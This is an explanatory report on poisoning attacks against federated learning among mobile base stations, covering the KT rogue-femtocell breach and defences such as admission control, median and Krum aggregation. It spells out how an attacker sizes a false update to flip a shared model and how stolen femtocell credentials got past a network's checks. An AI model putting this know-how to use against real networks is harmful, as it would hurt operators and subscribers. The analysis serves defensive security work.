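# Federated learning across base stations: how untrustworthy model updates get in and how they can be checked

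## How base stations train a shared model, and why one bad update can spoil it

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on many participants' data without moving the data. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the result, a model update, to a central server, which combines the updates into the next version. In a mobile network, the participants can be base stations, and the shared model can forecast each station's upcoming traffic. The method's main attraction is that the records never leave the station, but this also means the server has no direct way to tell whether an update came from honest training on real data. A single false update can distort the model for every station that uses it.

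### The network and one round of training

A base station is the radio equipment that connects phones in one area, or cell, to the operator's network. Together the base stations form the radio access network, which Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G*, describe as responsible for users' data and voice connections. The radio access network connects to the core network, which handles subscriptions, sessions and the route to the internet. A macro cell covers a wide area, typically from a mast. Small cells add capacity in crowded places, and a femtocell is a very small cell for a home or office. In federated learning, the server is an ordinary computer that combines the participants' model updates. It may be at a macro station, with the surrounding small cells as participants, or in the operator's management system.

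*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the macro-station version for traffic forecasting. Each small station logs its load in every interval and divides the log into training examples. The input of each example is the load in the last few intervals and at matching points in earlier cycles, such as the same hour on previous days. The correct output is the load that came next. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. Training adjusts θ to minimize the average squared gap between forecast and real load across all stations.

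Round *t* then has three steps:

1. The server sends the current shared model, θᵗ, to every station.
2. Each station *i* starts from θᵗ, trains on its own log and sends back its new parameters, θᵢᵗ. (Strictly, the update is the difference between θᵢᵗ and θᵗ, but the server knows θᵗ, so either one gives it the other.)
3. The server puts the returned parameters through an aggregation rule, the formula that combines them, and obtains θᵗ⁺¹.

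The usual aggregation rule is FedAvg, short for federated averaging, which Nguyen, Badrudeen and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Lightweight Transformer for Network-Layer Cyberattack Detection in O-RAN*, credit to McMahan and colleagues. In its simplest form, with *n* stations, it is a plain mean:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i^t$$

Another version weights each station by the number of records it trained on, *mᵢ*:

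$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}\,\theta_i^t$$

The weights make sense when stations are honest, since a model fitted to ten thousand records deserves more trust than one fitted to fifty. But neither formula limits how far one station's term can move the total.

Forecasting is the running example here, but channel estimation and intrusion detection bring their own complications. Channel estimation means using a known pilot signal to work out how the air between phone and station has distorted a transmission. Fang, Han and Schotten (2024), in *Robust Federated Learning for Wireless Networks*, study a design in which small stations train on data from nearby phones, so false data can get in without anyone tampering with a station. Intrusion detection sorts network traffic into types of attack, so an attacker has an obvious motive to spoil the model. Nguyen and colleagues'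 detector reached 94.89 percent accuracy overall but recognised only about a third of one rare class, attacks that use the ICMP protocol. An attacker could make the detector miss more of these attacks while barely changing its overall accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues state that their results do not demonstrate resistance to poisoned updates.

### Why operators would share updates, and how far they do

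The general case for federated learning developed around phones and other personal devices. Lim, Luong and colleagues (2019) argue in *Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Networks* that sending raw data to the data centre burdens the network links, that privacy law restricts what a company may collect, and that a round trip to a distant cloud takes too long for real-time decisions. Vandikas, Ickin and colleagues (2019) made the case for using it in telecoms in the equipment maker Ericsson's own technology review, reporting that switching to federated learning cut the information exchanged across the network without hurting accuracy.

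How much of this applies to base stations depends on the task and on who owns the stations. An operator already holds the load logs of its own cells, so keeping them secret from its own server is a weak reason to federate. Saving bandwidth is also a weak reason, at least for forecasting. A year of hourly loads is 8,760 numbers per cell. The small neural network that Fang and colleagues use has about 5,600 parameters, going by the layer sizes they list, and a station training a forecaster of that size would send more numbers in two rounds than a cell logs in a year. Bandwidth is a stronger reason for channel estimation, where one training sample is a grid of 612 by 14 values, about as many numbers as a year of hourly loads.

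The argument for federated learning is stronger between companies. Taksande, Kiran and colleagues (2025), in *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced*, note that firms are reluctant to give network logs to third parties, which hurts operators with few subscribers most. *Collective Grid* (2026) proposes that several operators train a joint forecast of energy demand, with each site learning from its own traffic, weather and battery readings and uploading only updates. Lan, Taghia and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning for Performance Prediction in Multi-Operator Environments*, consider operators whose infrastructure partly overlaps. These are also the settings where there is the least reason to trust a participant's updates without checking them.

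Central training is still the norm in deployment. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys O-RAN, a design for radio networks in which parts from different makers work together. It reports that the central management system usually trains the models and then installs them elsewhere. The standards body 3GPP has made the most progress on federated learning in the core network, where its specification *23.501v20.2.0* lets several data-analytics functions train one model together. ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025), the European edition of another 3GPP specification, covers the management of federated learning and uses the same core-network functions as its example of participants.

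According to Ericsson-LG and NEC's *Standardization of Federated Learning in 3GPP SA5* (2024), a working group did not agree to an earlier proposal with base stations as the participants. The scheme would require stations to expose their models and features to the management system, but the specification treats models as proprietary. This is an obstacle in a network with several suppliers, because averaging parameters only makes sense when every station runs the same model.

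Machine learning already runs on live radio equipment. According to TelecomTV's *T-Mobile 5G-Advanced network achieves world first with Ericsson AI-RAN innovation*, a neural network on Ericsson's radio hardware predicts radio conditions in large trials on T-Mobile's live traffic. But there appears to be no public account of a commercial network whose base stations train a shared model through federated learning. Researchers simulate such networks instead. Zhang and colleagues use real traffic records from Milan, Fang and colleagues generate their data with a 5G software toolbox, and Nguyen and colleagues divide one public dataset among five imaginary sites. The attacks below therefore threaten a design that engineers are still standardising, and the attacks' success rates come from simulation.

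### What the server cannot check

The server receives a list of numbers, without the load log or any record of the training run. Without the log, it cannot repeat the run. Lim and colleagues state the assumption usually made instead, that participants train on their real data and submit the true result, and add that it may not be realistic.

Existing safeguards can establish who sent an update and that nobody altered it on the way, but not how the sender computed it. The ETSI specification calls for the server and participants to reach an agreement and authenticate before they exchange anything. Taksande and colleagues describe a related form of federated learning in the core network, where TLS, the encryption that also secures web traffic, protects the exchange. The ETSI specification also calls for the network's managers to know how many rounds each participant joined, how many data samples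 it used and how long it trained. The server can count the rounds itself, but it relies on the station for the sample count, which determines the station's influence under weighted FedAvg.

Nokia's pending proposal, *Use case ambiguities and descriptions* (2026), would allow federated learning to start only when all participants can guarantee "secure aggregation", but would leave the details outside the standard. If the phrase has its usual cryptographic meaning, the server could recover only the sum of the updates, not any single one. This would help protect each station's data, since a curious party can infer things about that data from the station's parameters. But it would also prevent the server from inspecting individual updates, which are all it has to check.

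### How an update goes bad

Poisoning means corrupting the shared model on purpose, which an attacker can do in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies false records and the station trains on them as if they were real. Fang and colleagues simulated this with a thousand phones and ten small stations. Hostile devices sent out-of-date channel readings, the same reading repeatedly, or readings flipped around their mean. Flipped readings did a lot of damage, while out-of-date readings did little because they still resembled the true ones. When the attackers concentrated on one station and sent flipped readings, a hostile share of 30 percent was enough to make the model's error on false data match its error on genuine data, so the error no longer revealed the attack. Identical readings needed a share of 50 percent. Weighted FedAvg made the attack more damaging because the many hostile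 devices enlarged the targeted station's dataset, which increased that station's weight in the average.

In model poisoning the attacker skips the training and writes the update directly. The "fake traffic injection" of Zhang and colleagues belongs here, in spite of its name, since the fake station needs no traffic. The attacker picks a base model θ̂ towards which to drag the shared one, and the fake station sends

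$$\theta_i^t = \eta\,\hat{\theta} + (1-\eta)\,\theta^t$$

When the factor η is above 1, the update overshoots the base model, which offsets the opposing updates from honest stations. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the method with η starting at 10.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by either route. A model with a backdoor behaves normally on ordinary input but gives an output the attacker chose when a particular trigger appears. A forecaster with a backdoor might be wrong only after a certain sequence of loads, which a few phones could produce on demand, so tests of average accuracy would miss the backdoor.

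Bad updates can also come from faults, and the ETSI specification lists imprecise measurements, missing values and late records. A station with a broken counter trains correctly on wrong data, and its update can look just like data poisoning. Unlike a broken counter, an attacker may adapt to the defence. Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, whether through malice or fault. A defence that holds against Byzantine participants does not depend on identifying the cause.

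The operator needs to know whether a bad update came from a fake, hacked or faulty station, because the remedies differ. A fake station is the attacker's own device posing as a member of the network. Zhang and colleagues regard it as the realistic threat, since open-source software and emulators make one cheap to build, while modern security makes a genuine station hard to break into. But the server still has to accept the fake station, and the security that keeps intruders out of genuine stations should make that harder too. A hacked genuine station passes every identity check because its identity is real. Fang and colleagues call such a compromise unlikely, though they offer no measurement, and their judgement fits a guarded mast better than a femtocell in a customer's home (the case of the South Korean operator KT is relevant here). A faulty station has a valid identity and no attacker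 behind it, and it needs repair.

### One bad value among five

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a single parameter. Suppose the current shared value is 1.0. Four honest stations train and send back 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 1.0. A fifth station sends −9. The plain mean becomes

$$\frac{1.0 + 1.1 + 0.9 + 1.0 - 9}{5} = \frac{-5}{5} = -1.0$$

and the server sends −1.0 to all five stations as the starting point of the next round. One participant in five has flipped the sign of the parameter for everybody.

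The attacker can compute the −9 without seeing any honest updates, using the formula of Zhang and colleagues with a base value of 0, a shared value of 1.0 and η = 10. More generally, if the other stations average *h*, an attacker who wants the mean of *n* stations to equal *T* sends *nT* − (*n* − 1)*h*. In a network of a hundred stations, the same flip would require sending −199. A larger network requires a more extreme false value but never rules out the attack, which is why Zhang and colleagues can write that one malicious station manipulates the average "without constraints".

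In the weighted version, a false update can be smaller and still do the same damage. If the fifth station claims as many records as the other four combined, its weight rises to one half, and an update of −3 has the same effect as −9 in the unweighted version.

Anyone looking at the five numbers would reject the −9, and probably the −3. A 0.5 is harder to reject because it could be a legitimate update from an unusual cell. An attacker who sends 0.5 moves the mean only to 0.9, but can do so again in every round.

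### What a wrong forecast does to the network

Operators use load forecasts to decide where to put capacity and, increasingly, which equipment can sleep. 3GPP's *38.300v19.3.0* allows a base station to save energy by switching off a capacity booster cell, which adds capacity in a busy spot. The station typically bases this decision on load information and may first hand the cell's phones to neighbouring cells. Ericsson reports a 25 percent energy saving from a live system at the Taiwanese operator Far EasTone, in which a machine-learning model predicts whether to shut a component down, activate it or leave it alone. *Scalable Machine Learning-Based Approaches for Energy Saving* (2026) applies federated learning to the sleep decision itself and reports savings of more than 50 percent. There may be only one automated step between a poisoned forecast and a cell being switched off.

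If a forecast is too low for a stadium cell on the evening of a match, the booster cell goes to sleep and its phones crowd onto the neighbouring cells. In draft text for a study of such schemes, 3GPP warns that a wrong switch-off "may seriously deteriorate the network performance", since the remaining cells must carry the extra traffic, and it lists inaccurate load prediction among the known problems. A shared model can make this worse. The neighbours forecast with the same parameters, so they may underestimate their own load in the same hour and go to sleep too, whereas separately trained models would tend to err in different directions. A forecast that is too high does less harm, but it keeps cells on unnecessarily and leads the operator to put capacity where it isn't needed.

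An operator can limit the damage by monitoring live activity as well as forecasting it. Ericsson's system also monitors neighbouring cells, which makes it hard to mistake a busy cell for an empty one. Live monitoring helps less with decisions the operator must make well in advance, such as where to build.

Engineers have proposed four defenses against bad updates. The operator can accept updates only from stations that have proven their identity. The server can compare the updates in each training round and discard or reduce the influence of those that differ markedly from the rest. It can also check the updates, or the forecasts the model then makes, against data, measurements or another model that it has reason to trust. Finally, it can require proof, from protected hardware or cryptography, that a station ran the agreed training.

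## The case for controlling who takes part, and how that control has failed

Operators already pay for one defence, which is controlling what equipment joins the network. They have to keep out unauthorised equipment whether or not the network trains any models, because a station inside it carries people's calls, messages and payment codes. If that control works, someone with an emulator cannot submit a false update, and the server can keep combining updates with a plain mean.

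### A short list of known machines

Much of the research on poisoning is about a company training a model on phones it has never seen. An operator training on base stations knows far more about its participants, because it bought the machines, its staff or contractors installed them, and it has a record of where each one stands. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "cross-device" federated learning, in which the server picks a few of its thousands or billions of participants each round, from "cross-silo" federated learning, in which up to a hundred participants, typically organisations such as banks, all take part every round. Going by size alone, a cluster of small cells around a macro station is cross-silo.

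With a list that short, the operator can name every permitted participant, notice when one appears twice, and send a technician to one that behaves oddly. Checking the sender also avoids two difficulties of inspecting updates. The server doesn't have to decide whether a stadium cell's strange update is hostile, because the update keeps its full weight as long as the cell's identity is valid, and the check still works under secure aggregation.

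Ericsson's *Securing an open AI-driven mobile network* also tends to support controlling who takes part. It treats the ordinary controls in a cybersecurity framework from NIST, the US standards agency, as a first line of defence. It also warns that poisoning and related attacks are difficult to detect because models keep changing as they train on new data. That difficulty makes it more important to keep attackers out.

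### How a base station gets in

Details vary between operators, and between a mast and a femtocell, but the usual chain has three links.

1. The station identifies itself with a certificate. Its maker installs a private key, which is a secret number, and a certificate, which is a signed file stating that the matching public key belongs to this device. When the station connects, it signs a fresh message with the private key, and the operator's equipment checks the signature against the certificate. Larger stations usually exchange the maker's certificate for one from the operator when they first start up.
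2. The station and the operator's security gateway set up an encrypted tunnel. The gateway sits at the edge of the operator's network and proves its own identity in the same way. A femtocell typically reaches it over the customer's broadband line, and the tunnel stops anyone along that line from reading or altering the traffic.
3. A management server configures the station. It looks the device up in the operator's records and sends it software and settings, including a cell ID, the number by which the rest of the network knows the cell.

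Federated learning would add one more decision, which is whether to put the station on the list of participants kept by the server that combines the updates. An operator could therefore admit a femtocell to the network to carry calls but leave it out of the training.

The whole chain depends on the private key staying secret. A valid signature proves that the sender holds the key, and the gateway therefore treats the sender as the device that received the key at the factory. If somebody copies the key to another machine, that machine's signatures will also be valid. The signature also doesn't show what software the station is running. That requires attestation, in which protected hardware provides separate evidence about the software.

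### What the standards bodies ask for

3GPP's *Study on the security aspects of Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)* (TR 33.877, draft of November 2022) names two key issues for machine learning in the radio network, users' privacy and data poisoning. The models use data from phones and base stations to save energy, balance load and manage the handover of phones between cells. An attacker who controls some of the inputs therefore has what the draft calls "a potential control knob" over all three. However, the draft's entry for security requirements on poisoning is "N/A". A note explains that the effect of poisoning depends on the learning algorithm, which 3GPP does not standardise, and that countermeasures are therefore "left to the implementation".

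3GPP's version history dates the finished report to June 2023. A draft cover note for its approval, 3GPP's *Presentation of Report to TSG* (2023), lists no outstanding or contentious issues, so the working group apparently did not regard poisoning as an unresolved issue.

The draft offers the reassurance that an outside attacker would not know which algorithm the network uses and might have no way to tell whether the attack was working. This is reasonable for someone feeding false measurements into a model trained elsewhere, but it does not apply to federated learning, where a hostile participant receives the current model every round and can test it.

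The study did not examine base stations training a model together, and there is little work on that case. Sarikaya and Schott (2025) note in *Security and Privacy Implications of 3GPP AI/ML Services for 6G*, an expired draft for the internet standards body IETF, that 3GPP allows training inside the base station itself. But they describe federated learning with phones as the participants, and conclude that the security of such services needs further work.

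The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) goes further in naming the problem. Its "Model Control" entry covers an adversary "sending malicious local model updates in federated learning". The vulnerabilities listed there are weaknesses in how the network stores and transfers models. A hacked station doesn't need to exploit either kind of weakness, because its update goes through the encrypted tunnel and arrives exactly as the station sent it.

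The same catalogue, which is advisory, also lists threats that are closer to failures of admission control. An intruder at a site might use an unsecured maintenance port to steal private keys and certificates. A trusted developer might plant a backdoor in open-source code that later ends up in network equipment. An attacker who knows the learning algorithm and its settings might poison the data so slowly that the attack is very hard to detect.

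The O-RAN ALLIANCE also bases its architecture on "zero trust", a security doctrine under which defenders trust no device merely because of its location or owner, and assume that an adversary may already be inside the network. This conflicts with the argument from ownership. An operator following the doctrine would still check certificates, probably more often, but could not trust a station just because it owns it.

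### How many attackers it is realistic to assume

Attack papers commonly assume that the attacker controls between a fifth and a half of all participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that this will never happen in a deployed system. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter of them would be 250 million phones. Buying that many would cost more than $6 billion at their estimate of about $25 per device. An attacker could instead hijack other people's phones, but would then have to keep a huge network of them hidden from security software and employ engineers to update the malicious code as the app changes. Anyone who controlled that many phones could also make money more directly, through bank fraud or ransomware.

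Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate, from surveys and discussions with practitioners, that attackers could realistically use no more than 0.1 percent of participants for data poisoning and no more than 0.01 percent for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. They simulated both attacks at these rates on a system that combines updates by plain averaging. Data poisoning lowered accuracy from 83.4 to 81.4 percent on a handwriting task and from 85.4 to 85.3 percent on a set of shopping records. Model poisoning lowered accuracy to 73.4 percent on the handwriting task and 76.4 percent on the shopping records.

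They conclude from these results that even the undefended mean is highly robust. That seems right for data poisoning but generous for model poisoning, where the handwriting model lost ten points when one participant in ten thousand was an attacker. The simulations had at most 34,000 participants, so that loss took no more than three or four attackers.

Their argument for small groups is different. In simulations with fifty participants, data poisoning had no effect on the plain mean. For model poisoning, they argue from the setting, where participants have signed contracts and professionals maintain their software. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) reaches a similar view, although it presents an attack. Most model-poisoning methods need the compromised participants to coordinate, so an attacker in a cross-silo group would have to break into several well-guarded organisations and have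 the intruders communicate unnoticed. The paper concludes that coordinated attacks are "not a realistic threat in cross-silo FL".

How much of this transfers to base stations? The percentages do not transfer at all. A group of fifty stations cannot have 0.01 percent of its members compromised. It has none, or it has at least 2 percent. The useful quantity is the chance that at least one station is bad. If each of *n* stations is compromised with probability *p*, independently of the others, that chance is

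$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Nobody has measured *p* for base stations. If the figures for phones apply, a group of a hundred stations has about a 1 percent chance of containing at least one compromised member when *p* is 0.01 percent, and about a 10 percent chance when *p* is 0.1 percent. These odds favor the operator, but one compromised station would be enough to ruin an undefended mean.

By the same calculation, large shares of compromised stations are much less likely. With *p* at 0.1 percent, the chance that exactly twenty stations in a hundred have been compromised independently is less than one in 10³⁹. An attacker could reach 20 percent only through something the stations share, such as a software release, an administrator's account or a store of keys.

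Separate banks and hospitals have their own networks and security staff, so breaking into one gives an attacker little help with the next. But fifty base stations belonging to one operator in one city may run the same supplier's software and be controlled by the same management server, so breaking into one could help an attacker break into the rest.

Mouri and colleagues' own attack exploits this sort of common cause. Each compromised participant computes an honest update and then shifts it in a direction fixed in advance. They all shift in the same direction because they carry the same malware, which Mouri and colleagues suggest could arrive through a firmware flaw or a corrupted software update. The attackers exchange no messages that a firewall could catch, and in tests the attack got past eight defences. Mouri and colleagues' scenario involves phones, but one precedent they cite is Stuxnet,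 malware that targeted industrial control systems.

Shejwalkar and colleagues offer a partial answer, arguing that anyone able to control a double-digit share of participants, such as an insider, could probably control the server too and would then have no need to send false updates. This is convincing for an administrator of the management system, but less so for a corrupted software release from a supplier of small cells, which would reach every small cell without affecting a server from another maker.

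Their estimate also assumes that fake participants have already been dealt with. They write that if an attacker can run millions of fake accounts, the provider should fix its admission checks before deploying federated learning. The advice is sound, but the assumption means that their low figures are not evidence that admission control works. That evidence has to come from real networks, and in the best-documented recent case, admission control failed.

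### Eleven months inside KT's network

KT, a large South Korean operator, installs femtocells where its signal is weak. The country's privacy regulator reports in *The PIPC Sanctions KT Corporation for Data Breaches* (PIPC, 2026) that attackers extracted the authentication credentials from femtocells KT had lost and put them into their own devices. KT's network accepted these devices from 8 October 2024.

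Nearby phones connected to the rogue femtocells, which passed the traffic on to KT and let the attackers read it on the way. The attackers collected phone numbers and device identifiers from 16,647 subscribers. They combined these with names and birth dates, started mobile payments in the victims' names, and intercepted the confirmation codes sent by call or text. The payments totaled about 240 million won from 368 people. The access lasted 332 days, until 5 September 2025, and KT found out because customers complained about the payments. PIPC fined KT 53.979 billion won, which The Korea Times' *KT fined $37.4 mil. over data leak via illegal base stations* (2026) converts to $37.4 million.

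PIPC found failures at every stage. KT had set the femtocells' validity period to ten years, so the copied credentials stayed valid. It did not restrict which internet addresses a femtocell could connect from, and its network accepted connections from other carriers and from abroad. Some routes into the network bypassed the femtocell management servers. KT also managed its cell IDs badly, and PIPC says the system for detecting anomalies "was left unattended".

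A separate government investigation reported in December 2025. According to The Asia Business Daily's *KT Femtocell Hacking*, devices that police seized contained KT's certificates and server addresses, along with functions for forwarding traffic to third parties. The attackers presumably had the private keys too, since a certificate isn't secret and would not have been enough alone. The investigators found that KT had no security policy for certificates, server addresses or cell IDs when its femtocells were made and put into service.

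None of this involved federated learning. KT's attackers wanted payment codes and used their access to make money, much as Shejwalkar and colleagues would predict of people with privileged access to a network. Corrupting a traffic forecast earns nobody money directly, so the plausible culprits are saboteurs or, where several companies train a model together, a rival.

The KT case shows that home-made equipment can pass as a genuine station on a large commercial network for months. Zhang and colleagues did not specify how the fake station in their attack would get past the gateway. At KT, the attackers did not have to defeat the cryptography. They used real credentials from real femtocells, so a credential check would not have rejected them.

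Such a device might never have been invited to join a training group if the server that combines updates belonged to the management system. That server would presumably invite only stations the management system knew about, and a device that bypassed the management servers might not be among them. A copy of a known station would have a better chance, because it could answer in the original's name.

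The case gives even less support to the assumption that attackers could make up 20 percent of a group. PIPC's release does not include the number of rogue devices. A few would be a negligible share of a national fleet, though two would be a fifth of a local group of ten.

### Luring phones is not the same as joining the network

News reports often call any illegal transmitter a fake base station, but the differences between such transmitters matter here. NIST's *New NCCoE 5G Cybersecurity White Paper Available* (2026) describes a false base station as equipment that imitates a real 5G cell over the air so that phones connect to it. The white paper it announces reports tests of how 5G devices respond in six simulated scenarios. A false base station can deceive phones without a certificate from the operator, but it has no tunnel to the gateway and cannot send a model update to anyone.

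KT's rogue femtocells acted as false base stations to phones, and KT's network had also admitted them as equipment. Only the connection to KT matters for model poisoning, so the many reports of false base stations around the world are not evidence that a fake station could join in training.

A false base station could still do some harm to the training data. If it draws phones away from a real cell, that cell records less load than it should, trains on those records, and sends an update that underestimates demand. The effect would be local and would last only while the false station was transmitting. Admission control cannot prevent this, because the station sending the update is genuine. Phones cannot easily protect themselves either. The O-RAN ALLIANCE notes that 3GPP has studied digital signatures that would let a phone verify a station but has not agreed to adopt them.

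### Would better certificates have been enough?

Defenders of admission control can fairly blame what happened at KT on neglect. The measures that government investigators demanded seem like ones a careful operator would already have taken. KT must give its femtocells secure boot, which makes a device refuse to start software without a valid signature. It must also change the addresses of its authentication servers periodically, put firewalls around the registration system, watch for abnormal traffic, and manage security across the femtocells' whole supply chain.

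Of these measures, cancelling the credentials of each missing femtocell would have been the most direct remedy, provided that KT knew which ones were missing. Restricting internet addresses would have stopped connections from abroad and from other carriers, but perhaps not an attacker on a KT broadband line. A shorter validity period for certificates helps only if it is much shorter. A one-year certificate issued just before the break-in would have been valid for all 332 days of it. A 90-day certificate would have forced the attackers to renew at least three times, and KT could have checked at each renewal whether the device was one it had lost.

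Where the private key is stored probably matters most. If it is in a chip that signs messages but never releases the key, a thief who takes one femtocell gets one identity and can use it only while the stolen hardware is running. If software can read the key, the thief can copy the identity to any number of machines. The operator can look for signs of copying, such as one identity connecting from two places at once, but when a device is lost the original is usually switched off, so there is no second connection to notice.

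An operator could be even stricter about which stations take part in training. Excluding a femtocell from training only leaves the shared model with slightly less data to learn from, whereas cutting off its network access leaves a customer without a signal. The operator could limit training to stations on guarded sites with recently renewed certificates, and drop any that it has not inspected within a year. It would also need a record of who contributed to each round, similar to the system logs that the investigators told KT to keep for at least a year. Without that record, the operator could not tell how far back to go after discovering a fake participant.

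With all these measures in place, the KT attack as PIPC describes it would very likely have failed, or at least ended much sooner. The case is therefore strong evidence against assuming that admission control is working properly, but weaker evidence against relying on it once somebody has checked. A training server has no information about how well the certificates are managed, and even KT's own staff did not notice the problem for eleven months.

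### What a valid identity does not settle

Even flawless certificates cannot keep out a genuine station that has been hacked. According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE, an intruder with access to a maintenance port can inject malware as well as steal keys. PIPC stresses that KT owned, installed and ran its femtocells, and that subscribers only provided the space. That settles who is legally responsible, but KT's ownership does little to protect a femtocell that sits in a subscriber's home.

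Suppliers are harder to control because the operator lets their software in deliberately. The O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025) security update requires vendors to sign their applications and the management system to validate the signatures. This stops an outsider from slipping in an altered program. But if the attacker is inside the vendor, or has corrupted the code before the vendor signs it, the signature is valid and the management system will distribute the program to every station that runs it. Compromising a supplier is also the most likely way for an attacker to reach the large shares of compromised stations that independent break-ins cannot produce.

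Insiders at the operator can issue certificates or add stations to the list. Shejwalkar and colleagues are right that many of them could attack the server directly, so the choice of defence against bad updates makes no difference for those insiders.

When several operators train together, each has to rely on the others' security and on their openness about it. In a matter separate from the femtocells, PIPC found that KT learned in March 2024 that malware had infected its servers, did not report it, and later deleted logs. PIPC also found that another operator, LG Uplus, had reinstalled operating systems and decommissioned affected servers before an investigation into a leak there. The argument from contracts concerns large, professionally run companies like these, yet their partners in a joint forecast might have been the last to learn of such incidents.

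Even a station that nobody has attacked, with a valid certificate and approved software, can send a bad update because of a broken load counter or false readings from phones that no operator owns. Membership conditions can help a little. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting how much data each participant may contribute is highly effective against data poisoning, and an operator could impose such a limit on every station it admits. In Fang and colleagues' simulation, this would have reduced the targeted station's extra weight, but the readings would still have been false.

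## The case for comparing updates with one another

A station with a valid certificate can still send a bad update, so many researchers propose that the server examine the updates themselves. In each round, the stations start from the same shared model and train for the same task. If most of them are honest, their updates should roughly agree, which indicates what an honest update looks like. The server can then treat any update far from the rest as suspect, whatever the cause, without needing traffic data of its own.

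Comparing updates does require the server to see each one separately, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents. The server also has to stop using the plain mean. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single attacker can dictate the result even if the server chooses different fixed weights. How the server combines the updates therefore has to depend on the updates themselves.

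### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The simplest such rule is the coordinate-wise median. The server takes the parameters one at a time, sorts the stations' values and keeps the middle one. If $\theta_{i,k}^t$ is station *i*'s value for parameter *k*, the new shared value is

$$\theta_k^{t+1}=\operatorname{median}\{\theta_{1,k}^t,\dots,\theta_{n,k}^t\}$$

In the earlier example, five stations sent 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −9, and their mean was −1.0. Sorted, the values are −9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, so the median is 1.0. It would still be 1.0 if the fifth station had sent −9,000. As long as fewer than half the stations are bad, the median cannot fall outside the range of the honest values.

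For the trimmed mean, the server discards a share β of the values at each end and averages the rest:

$$\theta_k^{t+1}=\frac{1}{(1-2\beta)n}\sum_{i\in U_k}\theta_{i,k}^t$$

Here $U_k$ is the set of stations whose values remain. With β at 20 percent, the server drops the false value, −9, along with an honest one, 1.1, and averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 to get about 0.97. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives guarantees for both rules and requires β to be at least the attackers' share and less than one half. Both rules need little computation, since sorting *n* values for each of *d* parameters takes on the order of *d* · *n* · log *n* steps.

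Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who made war on the Byzantine Empire, compares whole updates instead of single parameters. The server first decides how many attackers, *f*, it wants to withstand. It then gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, $N_i$:

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert\theta_i^t-\theta_j^t\rVert^2$$

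The update with the lowest score becomes the new shared model. With five stations and *f* = 1, each score covers two neighbours. The two stations at 1.0 each score 0.01, those at 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.02, and the one at −9 scores about 198, so the server adopts 1.0.

Scoring each update by its distance to all the others would let two attackers cooperate. Suppose a sixth station joins the example as an accomplice and sends −1.0, which is exactly the mean of all six values. The mean always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server would adopt −1.0. Krum prevents this by leaving the most distant updates out of each score.

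Krum's guarantee requires 2*f* + 2 < *n*, which allows one bad station in five, three in ten, and just under half of a large group. The server has to compare every pair of updates, which takes on the order of *n*²(*d* + log *n*) steps. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, consider this a drawback when there are many participants. For a hundred stations and a forecaster with 5,600 parameters, that is about 56 million elementary steps, which an ordinary computer finishes in well under a second. Computing time is therefore hardly a reason to avoid Krum with base stations, though it is with a million phones.

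A stronger objection is that Krum discards every update but one. MultiKrum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, and engineers generally prefer it. They used it without a proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) supplied one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

When honest participants have similar data, the simple rules work well. Yin and colleagues divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits at random among 40 machines and corrupted the labels on two of them, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8, and so on. The false updates were moderate in size. Accuracy fell from 88.0 to 76.8 percent with the plain mean, but was 87.2 percent with the median and 86.9 percent with the trimmed mean. The random split gave every machine much the same mix of digits, but traffic is not distributed at random among base stations.

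### What the guarantees take for granted

All these guarantees hold only if most stations are honest. If half the stations send 1.0 and the other half send −9, comparing the values does not show which half is false. Independent break-ins are very unlikely to compromise half a group of base stations, but a corrupted software release could, and the server would then reject updates from the remaining honest stations as outliers.

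Unlike the median, the trimmed mean and Krum also require the operator to guess the maximum number of attackers. If the guess is too low, false updates get through, and if it is too high, the server throws away good ones.

The most troublesome assumption is that honest updates lie close together. Blanchard and colleagues treat them as independent draws from one distribution, scattered around the true gradient, which is the direction and distance the parameters ought to move. Their proof requires the scatter to be smaller than the length of that gradient by a factor that depends on *n* and *f*. For ten stations and two attackers the factor is exactly 6, so an honest update may typically miss the true gradient by no more than a sixth of its length. The true gradient shrinks towards zero as training nears its end, so the condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that each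 participant average over more of its records to reduce the scatter. This works if the scatter is due to chance, but if one station serves a stadium and another a residential street, their updates will differ however many records each station averages over.

Yin and colleagues' error rates depend on the same assumption. Suppose each of *n* stations has *r* records drawn from one common source, and a share α of the stations is bad. In the best-behaved class of training problems, the trimmed mean's error shrinks roughly in proportion to

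$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nr}}$$

No method can improve on this error bound by more than constant and slowly growing factors, or factors that depend on the number of parameters. The first term is the error the attackers add, and the second is ordinary sampling error. More records reduce both, because honest stations sampling the same source converge on the same answer.

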